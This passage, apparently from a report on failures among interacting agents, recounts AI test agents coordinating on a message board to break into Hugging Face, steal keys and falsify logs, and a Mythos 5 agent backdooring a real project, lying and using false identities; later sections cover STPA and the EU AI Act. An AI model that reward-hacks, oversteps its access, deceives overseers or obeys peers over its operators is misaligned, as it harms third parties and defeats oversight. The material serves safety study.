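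Most of the attackers hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would show how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Some agents were counted in more than one category. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

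### Agents that risked their own tasks

Even so, some agents gave up their own chances of solving their tasks to help the group. Several experiments could end the run of the agent that performed them or make its task unsolvable, and that agent would gain nothing from the results. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left.

Agents recruiting volunteers for experiments could be insistent. When one agent tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run by two hours, another told it that it had nothing left to lose, that the information would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The first agent appears to have gone ahead. In an earlier experiment, a volunteer announced what it was about to do and never reported back. After ten minutes, the others declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat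 the test.

This behaviour looks less strange if the agents cared even slightly about each other's results. Suppose an agent has a probability s of passing its own task. An experiment would end its run but raise the chances of N other agents by d each. If the agent values another agent's pass at w times its own, it should volunteer when

wNd > s.

If the agent has a 5% chance of passing and the experiment would give 200 others one extra percentage point each, the others gain two expected passes. The agent should volunteer if it values another agent's pass more than 2.5% as much as its own. An agent that had already seen its flag believed the grader would disqualify it, so its chance of passing was close to zero and almost any concern for the others was enough reason to volunteer. One such agent, with a very large budget left, reasoned that "Our own utility maybe already near zero" and agreed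 to stop early.

This generosity had limits. The agent that had first proposed one type of experiment prepared its own version, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high. The group was also wrong about the grader, so agents that already had a correct flag may have given up a pass for information nobody needed.

### Conflicts, vetoes and refusals

The agents often interfered with each other's work. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared equipment, but these worked only when other agents heeded them. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. During the attack, a group of agents complained that another had ignored their requests to pause and was blocking their queue.

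Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. At least once, an agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A different agent gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

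Some agents refused to join after reading the board, and at least one took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and no email was sent. These objections seldom changed what the group did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

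### The damage

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one. They went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data, and took passwords and keys for cloud services and the company's internal messaging. They also broke into an application a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack.

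Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who the attacker was, reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of AI. But when its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

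The attack on Hugging Face ended without OpenAI's intervention. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 1:30 am on 12 July, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its own research systems. Some of those agents belonged to a separate test and used a different model, but they had found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

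### Cooperation against the operator

The agents cooperated against OpenAI, which had asked each of them to make an honest attempt at one task, and against Hugging Face, a third party. They cooperated fairly well, which is usually what designers want from agents, but Hammond and colleagues would call this case collusion by "jointly misaligned" agents.

The agents also shared an error. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and had reason to read the paper the same way. The mistaken conclusion then spread through the board to agents that had not read the paper. A group that pools its information should ordinarily catch more mistakes than one agent can, but none of these agents had seen a result from the real grader. Their agreement made them more confident without adding evidence, as happened when two Patriot batteries near Karbala reported the same false missile.

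Testing one agent at a time would have missed most of this. Suppose an attack requires four discoveries, and a single agent has a 1% chance of making each one, so its chance of making all four is 1 in 100 million. If 700 agents share what they find, the group has about a 99.6% chance of making all four. Testing the same 700 agents separately would not reveal the danger, because the chance of any of them completing the attack alone would still be below 1 in 100,000. The real advantage was smaller, since copies of one model tend to overlook the same things and the agents wasted effort on conflicts. Still, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

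An agent tested alone also has no peers to reassure it. The agent that hesitated until another posted "GO" might have passed such a test. Tests of whole populations of agents, and drills for stopping them, are meant to cover what single-agent tests miss.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents built a message board during training, and an internal team noticed it that month. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the software server. OpenAI repaired the server, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests three days later. The people in charge of the response had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, and without that understanding, each warning could be mistaken for an ordinary technical fault.

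### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The only payment they accepted was about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded.

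The three investigators could not run the research model, and the transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise them. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, so its summaries may make those agents look better organised or better intentioned than they were. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule it out.

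The records were not entirely reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained entries that agents had falsified as tests. The known cases were small and obvious, but subtler ones would be harder to find. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Those logs may be separate from the transcripts, a difference that matters to anyone who plans to supervise agents by reading their logs. The numbers of agents and messages are probably sound, since the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

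### Careless isolation, reward hacking or loss of control

Some security specialists see a familiar kind of failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. It recommends established remedies, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code and limiting what each password gives access to. Four other incidents, found by Anthropic, support this reading. In these, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests that had internet access by mistake.

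Better isolation would probably have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a server that could reach the internet, and OpenAI had not applied its existing monitoring to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But weak isolation does not explain why the agents tried to get out, and they succeeded partly by finding previously unknown flaws.

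In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, which it calls a common problem, but describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, great persistence and the influence of other agents. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided some evidence that the problem is common when it reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Reward hacking is the best explanation of what the agents wanted, although a reward hack in the usual sense raises the actual score, and this attack could raise only an imagined one. OpenAI also says in the technical report that the agents were looking for solutions to steal, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. The second account fits better with OpenAI's statement in its public summary that most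 agents already had the correct flag.

Others see the attack as a warning about loss of control. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger thezvi mainly blames a "total failure of alignment training", the training meant to keep a model's behaviour in line with its developer's wishes. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* treats the attack as one of a series of incidents that summer in which organisations lost control of AI agents. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" in its public summary but an "outlier" in its technical report.

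The facts support a limited version of this view. OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI's knowledge, and no agent reported it. But they rarely tried to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks, and some agreed to end their own runs. They seem to have been pursuing a passing grade rather than lasting power or survival. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent with a trivial goal can still do serious damage.

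Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, took a more cynical view. He told Straight Arrow News, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's first announcement in July was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI did have an interest in advertising its models' capabilities, but the attack itself is not in doubt, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

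### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It then added the standing instructions and surrounding software from its public product, which it identifies as ChatGPT in one place and as its coding tool Codex in another. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined.

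This is encouraging evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on the set-up, as it did in Elbaum and Panter's wargames. It also weakens the claim that ordinary users of OpenAI's products faced the same risk. But a low rate of misbehaviour is less reassuring when there are many agents. If 20% of agents misbehaved before the change and 0.2% after it, about 20 agents in a run of 10,000 would still misbehave. A single agent started the message board in July, and most of the agents that found it during the attack joined in. To show that the production set-up prevents such an attack, OpenAI would need to test it on agents that can find and influence each other.

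OpenAI also withdrew ExploitGym and shut down the research model. It now requires the reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is training models to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

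### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure, a similar test in Britain went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents had to break into a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

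In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent found a software project whose name matched a keyword from the test. The project had no connection with AISI, but the agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into it as a way to reach its target.

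The agent submitted the code together with a genuine bug fix. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, altered the record and used a second false identity to vouch for the first. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to accept or run the code. The project's maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

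As at OpenAI, a wrong belief about the test led an agent to attack outsiders. Some of AISI's instructions contained an error that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. They had no instruction against deceiving people, because AISI had not thought one necessary. The cases differ in that OpenAI's agents discussed emailing a real person and rejected the idea, while the Mythos 5 agent had no peer to object and went much further. This is one comparison between different models, so it does not show that groups are more restrained, and in every other respect OpenAI's group made matters worse.

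AISI's agents were not fully separate either. One left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This makes the models harder to compare. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The Hacker News points out that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two under matching conditions. Most of the 17 actions also came from one agent's persistent effort, so they are not independent evidence of how the model tends to behave.

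### What the replays showed

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October. Both restarted the model from a point partway through the incident to see what it would do. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This is strong evidence that the models differ, because all of them faced similar circumstances. Each replay began after the agent had already gone a long way towards the attack, so the 83% figure does not show how often Mythos 5 would attack in a new test.

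AISI tested whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the simulation. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would cause harm, the model often said it would, but still attacked when they let it continue.

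Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded in its reasoning that its targets were simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Claude models. If the model had merely been confused, one would expect errors in both directions and fewer attacks once it had better information. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* notes that false reasoning can make a harmful action look harmless to a monitor that reads it. OpenAI's monitors also rely on models' reasoning.

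The three other models in Anthropic's replays attacked far less often, perhaps because they were better trained, because they suspected they were being tested, or both. The attack rate alone is not enough to tell which. Mythos 5 had used its belief that nothing was real as an excuse to attack, but a model that holds back because it suspects a test might attack when it is sure there is none.

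## How the cases differ and which fields are most exposed

Three of the six cases involved systems that followed fixed rules people had written: Patriot batteries, a selling program and data centres. Two others were simulations. The attack on Hugging Face was the only case in which AI models did real damage. The table compares the cases by the four ways other agents can make a wrong goal worse.

| Case | Goal as written | What it left out | Other agents | How they made it worse | Time for people to act | What stopped the harm |
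|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Fire at tracks that look like incoming missiles | Friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment; interference between radars | Friendly aircraft and other batteries | Shared error | About a minute for the Tornado | An order not to fire without approval |
| Selling program, 2010 | Sell 9% of the last minute's volume | The price | Thousands of traders and their programs | Feedback loop; shared error | 13 minutes from the first sale to the lowest price | An automatic five-second pause |
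| Data centres, 2024 | Leave the grid after three voltage dips in a minute | The effect of many sites leaving together | Other data centres; switches on the power line | Shared error | 16 seconds | The grid absorbed the loss and operators lowered the voltage |
| Network defenders (simulated) | Lose few points for captured machines, restores and disruption | The cost of needless removals; the data on the servers | Scripted attackers | Exploitation | Not measured | No real network was at risk |
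| Nuclear crises (simulated) | Gain territory | The damage from war | Rival AI models | Feedback loop | No person took part | The game ended |
| OpenAI's test agents, 2026 | Produce the correct flag | How the agent got it; honest reports of impossible tasks | About 1,200 agents, mostly copies of one model | Harm to a third party; shared error | Days | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face locked out the rest |

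The Tornado shootdown fits none of the four ways, because one broken transponder in a friendly aircraft was enough to cause it. The batteries near Karbala, however, shared an error.

People with more time did not always use it. Nobody could have intervened in Virginia within 16 seconds, but OpenAI had days and did not recognise the warnings. *SoK*, a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), therefore proposes measuring the whole period from the first unsafe behaviour until someone contains it, including the time people need to check an alert, interpret it and find out who may act on it.

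### Hostile and indifferent agents

In the four real cases, most of the damage came from agents that were not looking for a mistake to exploit. The pilots in Iraq wanted to get home, and the data centres needed steady power. Sarao did try to deceive other traders in 2010, but he was probably not the main cause of the crash. This is weak evidence that hostile agents matter less, because an army has good reason to keep quiet when an enemy fools its air defences, whereas a crash or a blackout leads to a public inquiry.

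Opponents who look for errors also find them much faster than agents who only trigger them by accident. Patriot batteries rarely shot down friendly aircraft, but no pilot was trying to look like a missile. An enemy who knew the software's criteria could have sent cheap drones along a flight path that fit those criteria and made the batteries waste missiles. A test with ordinary traffic can estimate the accident rate, but it is little help in predicting what an opponent could achieve.

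Variety among systems protects well against accidents but less well against attackers. Suppose ten companies each run a defence program that has a 10% chance of containing a usable flaw. If they all run the same program, an attacker has a 10% chance of being able to break into all ten, and otherwise can break into none. If they run ten independent programs, the chance that all ten are vulnerable falls to 1 in 10 billion, but the chance that at least one is vulnerable rises to about 65%, which helps an attacker who needs only one way in.

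### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

After the Virginia event, engineers could read the counting rule and work out which settings would have kept the sites connected. No one can do this for a language model. In Touchent's experiment, an instruction about which language to think in made Claude Sonnet launch far more often, and nobody could have predicted that from reading the instruction.

However, readable rules are useful only if someone reads the rules of interacting systems together. The grid operators did not have the data centres' settings, and Patriot's designers did not foresee how several radars would affect each other.

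Learned behaviour also makes indifferent agents act more like hostile ones. A dip counter cannot look for a better way to reach its goal. OpenAI's agents were not trying to harm Hugging Face, but they searched its systems for weaknesses as an attacker would, to help them pass a test. Fixed rules did the worst actual damage in these cases, including three deaths, but the systems that used them also had far more authority than any learned system.

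### Six criteria of exposure

A field is more exposed if:

- an opponent has reason to look for errors;
- the systems act faster than people can react;
- many systems share one design;
- the effects are irreversible;
- engineers have little chance to test in real conditions;
- nobody has authority over all the agents.

A rough formula shows how these criteria combine. Let the expected harm in a year be

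H = n × q × m × L × u,

where n is the number of encounters with other agents, q is the chance that an encounter triggers the error, m is the number of systems that then fail together, L is the damage from each, and u is the share of the damage that nobody prevents or reverses.

A system with 10,000 encounters a year and an error rate of 1 in 20,000 fails about once every two years. If an opponent can trigger the error in 1% of encounters, the system fails 100 times a year. If 50 copies fail together, the harm is 50 times greater, but a safeguard that prevents or reverses 98% of the damage cancels this increase. Opponents raise the error rate (q), and poor testing leaves it high. Shared designs raise the number of copies that fail together (m). Speed and irreversibility raise the share of damage that is not prevented or reversed (u), while someone with authority over all the agents can lower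 it.

The formula treats the factors as independent, which they often are not. An attacker may wait until most copies are vulnerable. Damage can also grow faster than m, since one data centre disconnecting from the grid does no harm but a hundred might cause a blackout.

| Criterion | Defence | Cyber operations | Power and water | Finance | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for errors | The enemy | Criminals and states | Saboteurs; companies that game electricity prices | Rival traders | Saboteurs, but few others |
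| Time to react | About a minute or less against missiles | Minutes to hours | Seconds for power, longer for water | Seconds to minutes | Seconds |
| Shared designs | Batteries of the same type | Popular software and AI models | Typical protection settings | Similar trading and pausing rules | Vehicles in one fleet |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent | Stolen data stays stolen | Power usually returns within hours, but damaged equipment needs replacing | Exchanges can cancel trades | Deaths are permanent |
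| Real-world testing | Only war provides a real enemy | Simulators differ from real networks | Nobody can black out a region as a test | Simulated traders differ from real ones | Road trials are possible |
| Authority over all agents | None over the enemy | None over attackers | Regulators, with exemptions for some customers | Exchanges and regulators | Traffic authorities, in part |

### What is in use, and with how much authority

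**Defence.** American Patriot crews must now consent to each engagement, and the Pentagon says that people still make the critical decisions. Investigators have documented the danger Patriot poses to friendly aircraft, both in Iraq and in later tests. Language models have an advisory role. Escalation between AI advisers is still a prediction, because the evidence for it comes from games.

In cyber operations, fixed-rule playbooks can disconnect or wipe a machine without human approval, but defenders that learn do not seem to be in everyday use. Thapa and colleagues say newer AI can support jobs such as sorting alerts, summarising incidents and ranking weaknesses, with people checking the results. They also point out that attackers can use AI whenever it helps, whereas defenders must first meet requirements on safety, false alarms and accountability. The attack on Hugging Face is documented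 evidence of what autonomous attackers can do to a real company, but the evidence that learned defenders cope badly with unfamiliar attackers comes from simulators.

**Power and water.** Protective switches on the grid have full authority because no person could isolate a faulty line in a few hundredths of a second. The events in Virginia and Spain show how such equipment can fail together. AI seems to have a smaller role. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of examples for applying the EU's AI law, describes systems that forecast demand or warn a control centre of a likely power cut and leave the decision to an operator. It also describes an AI pressure sensor for drinking water. The examples do not show how common such systems are. Water moves slowly and can be stored in tanks, so operators usually have more time to respond than on a power grid. None of the six cases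 involves water, so the danger there is expected rather than documented.

**Finance.** Trading programs place orders without a person approving each one, and firms' systems stop trading automatically. The crash of 2010 and the disorderly market opening of 24 August 2015 are documented examples of the danger when firms' systems share the same rules, and the 2010 crash also involved a feedback loop. The evidence that trading programs that learn can collude comes from simulations.

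**Transport.** Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. The European Commission also describes AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic it observes, and systems that give some road users priority. It warns that a malfunction could cause collisions or obstruct ambulances. In Hammond and colleagues' simulations, models with different driving conventions obstructed an ambulance even though each worked as intended, and real vehicles might do the same. Simulated drivers are weak evidence about real roads, so this danger is also mainly expected rather than observed.

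Cyber operations look like the most exposed of the five fields in 2026. They meet nearly all the criteria, and autonomous AI agents have already done damage there that nobody ordered. Errors in defence could be far worse, but armies say that people still make the critical decisions. Finance has many opponents and very fast programs, but an exchange can pause every agent in a market at once and cancel some of the trades afterwards, an advantage the other fields lack.

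### How failures spread between systems

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, screened 250 publications and kept 226. They sorted these by five aspects of risk, with some publications counted under more than one. Of the 226, 157 covered new capabilities for attack and defence, 65 covered ways of infiltrating AI systems, 40 covered loss of control and 35 covered organisations' ability to respond. Only 23 covered failures that spread from one system to another. They call this evidence sparse and say that such failures are hard to observe. They also warn that the counts reflect the amount of published evidence, not how often each problem occurs.

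The survey describes four ways AI could help a failure spread. AI can add software links between systems that were physically separate. It can act too fast for operators to respond. Many operators can depend on the same model, so one compromised update affects them all. Nearby protective systems can also react to each other's actions and make a disturbance worse.

Simple equipment already did the last of these in Virginia in 2026. The survey's search terms covered newer technology, such as language models and AI agents, so it would have missed most events of this kind. There is therefore probably more evidence on spreading failures than the count of 23 suggests, although little of it concerns AI. The survey also contrasts fast AI failures with physical ones that take hours, but the Iberian grids collapsed in about 90 seconds with no AI involved.

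Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant. An attacker corrupts a document the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching operation. A tired operator accepts the advice. The switching strains neighbouring systems, and other programs reuse the same false information, which delays the repair.

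For dangerous or irreversible actions, the survey recommends *bounded deployment*, which means giving an AI system authority that is limited, visible and reversible. This would help with a system like the assistant, whose mistakes start in one place. It would have helped less in Virginia in 2024, because the trouble came from the number of dip counters. Each counter already had authority over only one site, and people could reverse what it had done.

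The survey, whose search ended in January 2026, found stronger evidence for attacks in which AI assisted people than for fully autonomous attacks on infrastructure. OpenAI's agents have since carried out an attack that nobody directed, but they attacked a technology company, not a power grid or waterworks.

### SIPRI's warning about interacting agents

In *Before It's Too Late*, a 2025 essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva argue that making each AI agent safe will not make groups of them safe. They describe four risks. Hostile actors may trick agents into revealing secrets or spreading malicious software. Agents with the same goal may coordinate badly, for example while running a laboratory that handles dangerous germs. Agents with conflicting goals may escalate conflicts. Large groups may develop abilities or habits that no single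 agent has, such as getting around their developers' safeguards.

In the escalation example, two states use AI for cyber operations. The attacking agent learns that bolder attacks achieve more, and the defending agent learns that striking back works better than blocking. Each then gives the other a reason to escalate. This is plausible and resembles what happened in Payne's nuclear games. The CAGE simulations are little help in judging it, however, because most of their attackers follow scripts and their defenders cannot strike back.

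The fourth prediction has held up best. Less than a year after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents formed an unplanned group and escaped their test environment together. The essay's historical evidence is weaker. It counts the temporary fall in market value during the 2010 flash crash as a cost of about $1 trillion.

SIPRI points out that no framework requires or helps AI companies to test how their agents behave with other companies' agents. It proposes neutral test environments, coordinated by bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, and common rules of conduct for agents. Such environments would fill that gap, but all the agents in the Hugging Face attack used OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI could have studied them as a group without any other company's help.

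### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage the risks, keep technical documentation and put the systems through a conformity assessment. One high-risk category covers AI systems used as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or that would endanger them if it failed or malfunctioned. A system used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

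This definition covers faults better than wrong goals. The dip counters in Virginia, for example, neither failed nor malfunctioned. An AI system with the same flaw, intended only to keep a company's computers running, might fall outside both parts of the definition unless regulators interpreted "failure" to include a harmful rule that works as written.

The European Commission's examples also concentrate on direct harm from one system. The Commission classes AI that controls traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts imbalances on the power grid every 15 minutes. It accepts that a bad forecast could mislead companies in the electricity market and so affect the grid's stability, but reasons that the system has no direct link to that harm. In the 2010 and 2024 cases, the link between the system and the harm was also indirect, because it ran through other agents.

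The European Commission also places a system that warns a control centre of coming power cuts outside the high-risk category. It reasons that a false warning does not itself cause a power cut, because the operator decides what to do. But the Patriot crews also had the final say, and they usually trusted the screen. The boundary is hard to draw, because AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. These examples accompany draft guidelines, which the Commission says are not exhaustive and may change.

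Systems used only for cybersecurity also fall outside the infrastructure category, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in its summary of the draft. This exclusion would probably cover the agents in CAGE, although a defender that wrongly disconnected a power station's control computer could do physical harm.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the amended text in *Article 2 Scope*, this holds regardless of who operates the system or whether anyone has modified it for that use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons, which include the EU treaties and the role of international law in defence. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's research model was never meant for release and its test was supposed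 to be isolated, so a similar test in Europe might well have been exempt until the agents escaped.

None of the six cases would clearly have come under the infrastructure rules. Two were military or simulated military decisions, and the stock market is not on the list of infrastructure. The data centres' counters were probably too simple to qualify as AI.

The European Union's rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Those for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law will apply from 2 August 2028.

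Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a whole model of system, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical units afterwards. This means companies don't have to certify old designs again, but it also allows more copies of an unexamined design to enter service, much as the Texas grid rule leaves most existing data centres with their old settings.

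## Methods for designing and testing such systems

Providers of high-risk systems must find the risks before they can manage them, as the EU's AI Act will require. Engineers have traditionally looked mainly for parts that might break. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, they start from each part and ask how it might fail. Engineers could find the worn valve in the hospital pump with either method, but neither is well suited to finding a dosing rule that ignores kidney disease.

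*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes an accident that such methods would miss. During a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would choose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed instructions, and no part had failed.

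### Hazard analysis with STPA

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the *hazards*, the system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. Next they check how each command could cause a hazard. Finally they work out why an unsafe command might occur, and write requirements to prevent it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that commands can come from people, teams, programs or AI agents.

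The US Missile Defense Agency used a method based on STPA to assess its ballistic missile defences, which connect radars, ships and interceptors from separate programmes. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) illustrates the method with a fictional interceptor. In this example, the hazard is an accidental launch, and the command analysed is "fire enable", which tells a launch station to start accepting launch orders.

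| How the command could go wrong | Could this contribute to an accidental launch? |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | No. The station rejects all launch orders, which may let an enemy missile through but launches nothing |
| The computer gives it by mistake | Yes, if another wrong command follows |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Not if it is late. If it is early, other errors have longer to cause a launch. If it gets out of order with "fire disable", the station may stay able to fire |
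| It stops too soon | Does not apply, because it is a single signal |

The analysts then looked for ways the computer could give the command by mistake, and found two in which every component works as intended. The computer sends "fire enable" when an operator enters "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track. Operators choose the criteria for retiring old tracks. If they switched off every criterion, which the software allows, old tracks would stay active indefinitely, and one mistaken "weapons free" would enable firing with no threat in the sky. The second route begins with a routine test on a simulator. If someone reconnects live interceptors, the fire control computer registers the change after a short delay, and a test command sent during that delay would reach a live launch station.

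The same four questions might have exposed the danger in the 2003 order to ready the launchers near Karbala. But the danger is easy to see in hindsight, and an analyst in 2002 would have had hundreds of other entries to consider.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. A controlled experiment supports the claim about coverage better than the claim about cost. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA and the two older methods to a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision warning system. The students found more distinct safety requirements with STPA but needed more time, though experienced analysts might work faster. The experiment also counted requirements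 rather than accidents prevented, and finding more requirements does not always make a system safer.

Analysts can find an interaction only if their diagram includes both sides of it. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts that its designers can control to some extent. Under this advice, the engineers of one Virginia data centre would have left out the neighbouring sites, whose dip counters they could not change. Leveson and Thomas's handbook describes a similar case, in which a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled all the cars when they travelled on ferries in Washington state, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. The rental company had no reason to include a ferry in its diagram. The Missile Defense Agency was in a better position because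 it was responsible for the combined system. Grid operators and stock exchanges are likewise responsible for part of theirs.

A neural network's learned behaviour has no list of separate commands to check, so Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, divided a simulated delivery drone's flight into phases and varied the conditions in one of them, flying around a tree. The drone succeeded in all 20 flights without wind, but in only 55% at a wind speed of 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. The researchers concluded that it was safe only in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. Even in still air, it sometimes passed closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which the success rate did not show. The researchers acknowledge that such testing cannot find every dangerous situation. The drone flew alone, so the tests did not cover what happens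 when two drones avoid the same tree.

STPA takes a great deal of skilled labour, though it does not slow a system down in use. AI tools can now do some of this work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and finds new hazards, including that someone could doctor the system description to steer the analysis. Requirements can also be harder to meet than to write. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the requirement that safeguards always match or exceed an AI model's actual capabilities. OpenAI could not have met that requirement in July 2026, because it did not know what its agents could do together.

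### Planning when the stakes are uncertain

Hazard analysis may show that a goal omits something, but it does not show how much each thing is worth. The guard in the two-site example had a complete list of sites and still lost more than necessary by treating a guess about site B's value as a fact. Suppose the guard admits that B may be worth anything from 2 to 4, while A is worth 4.

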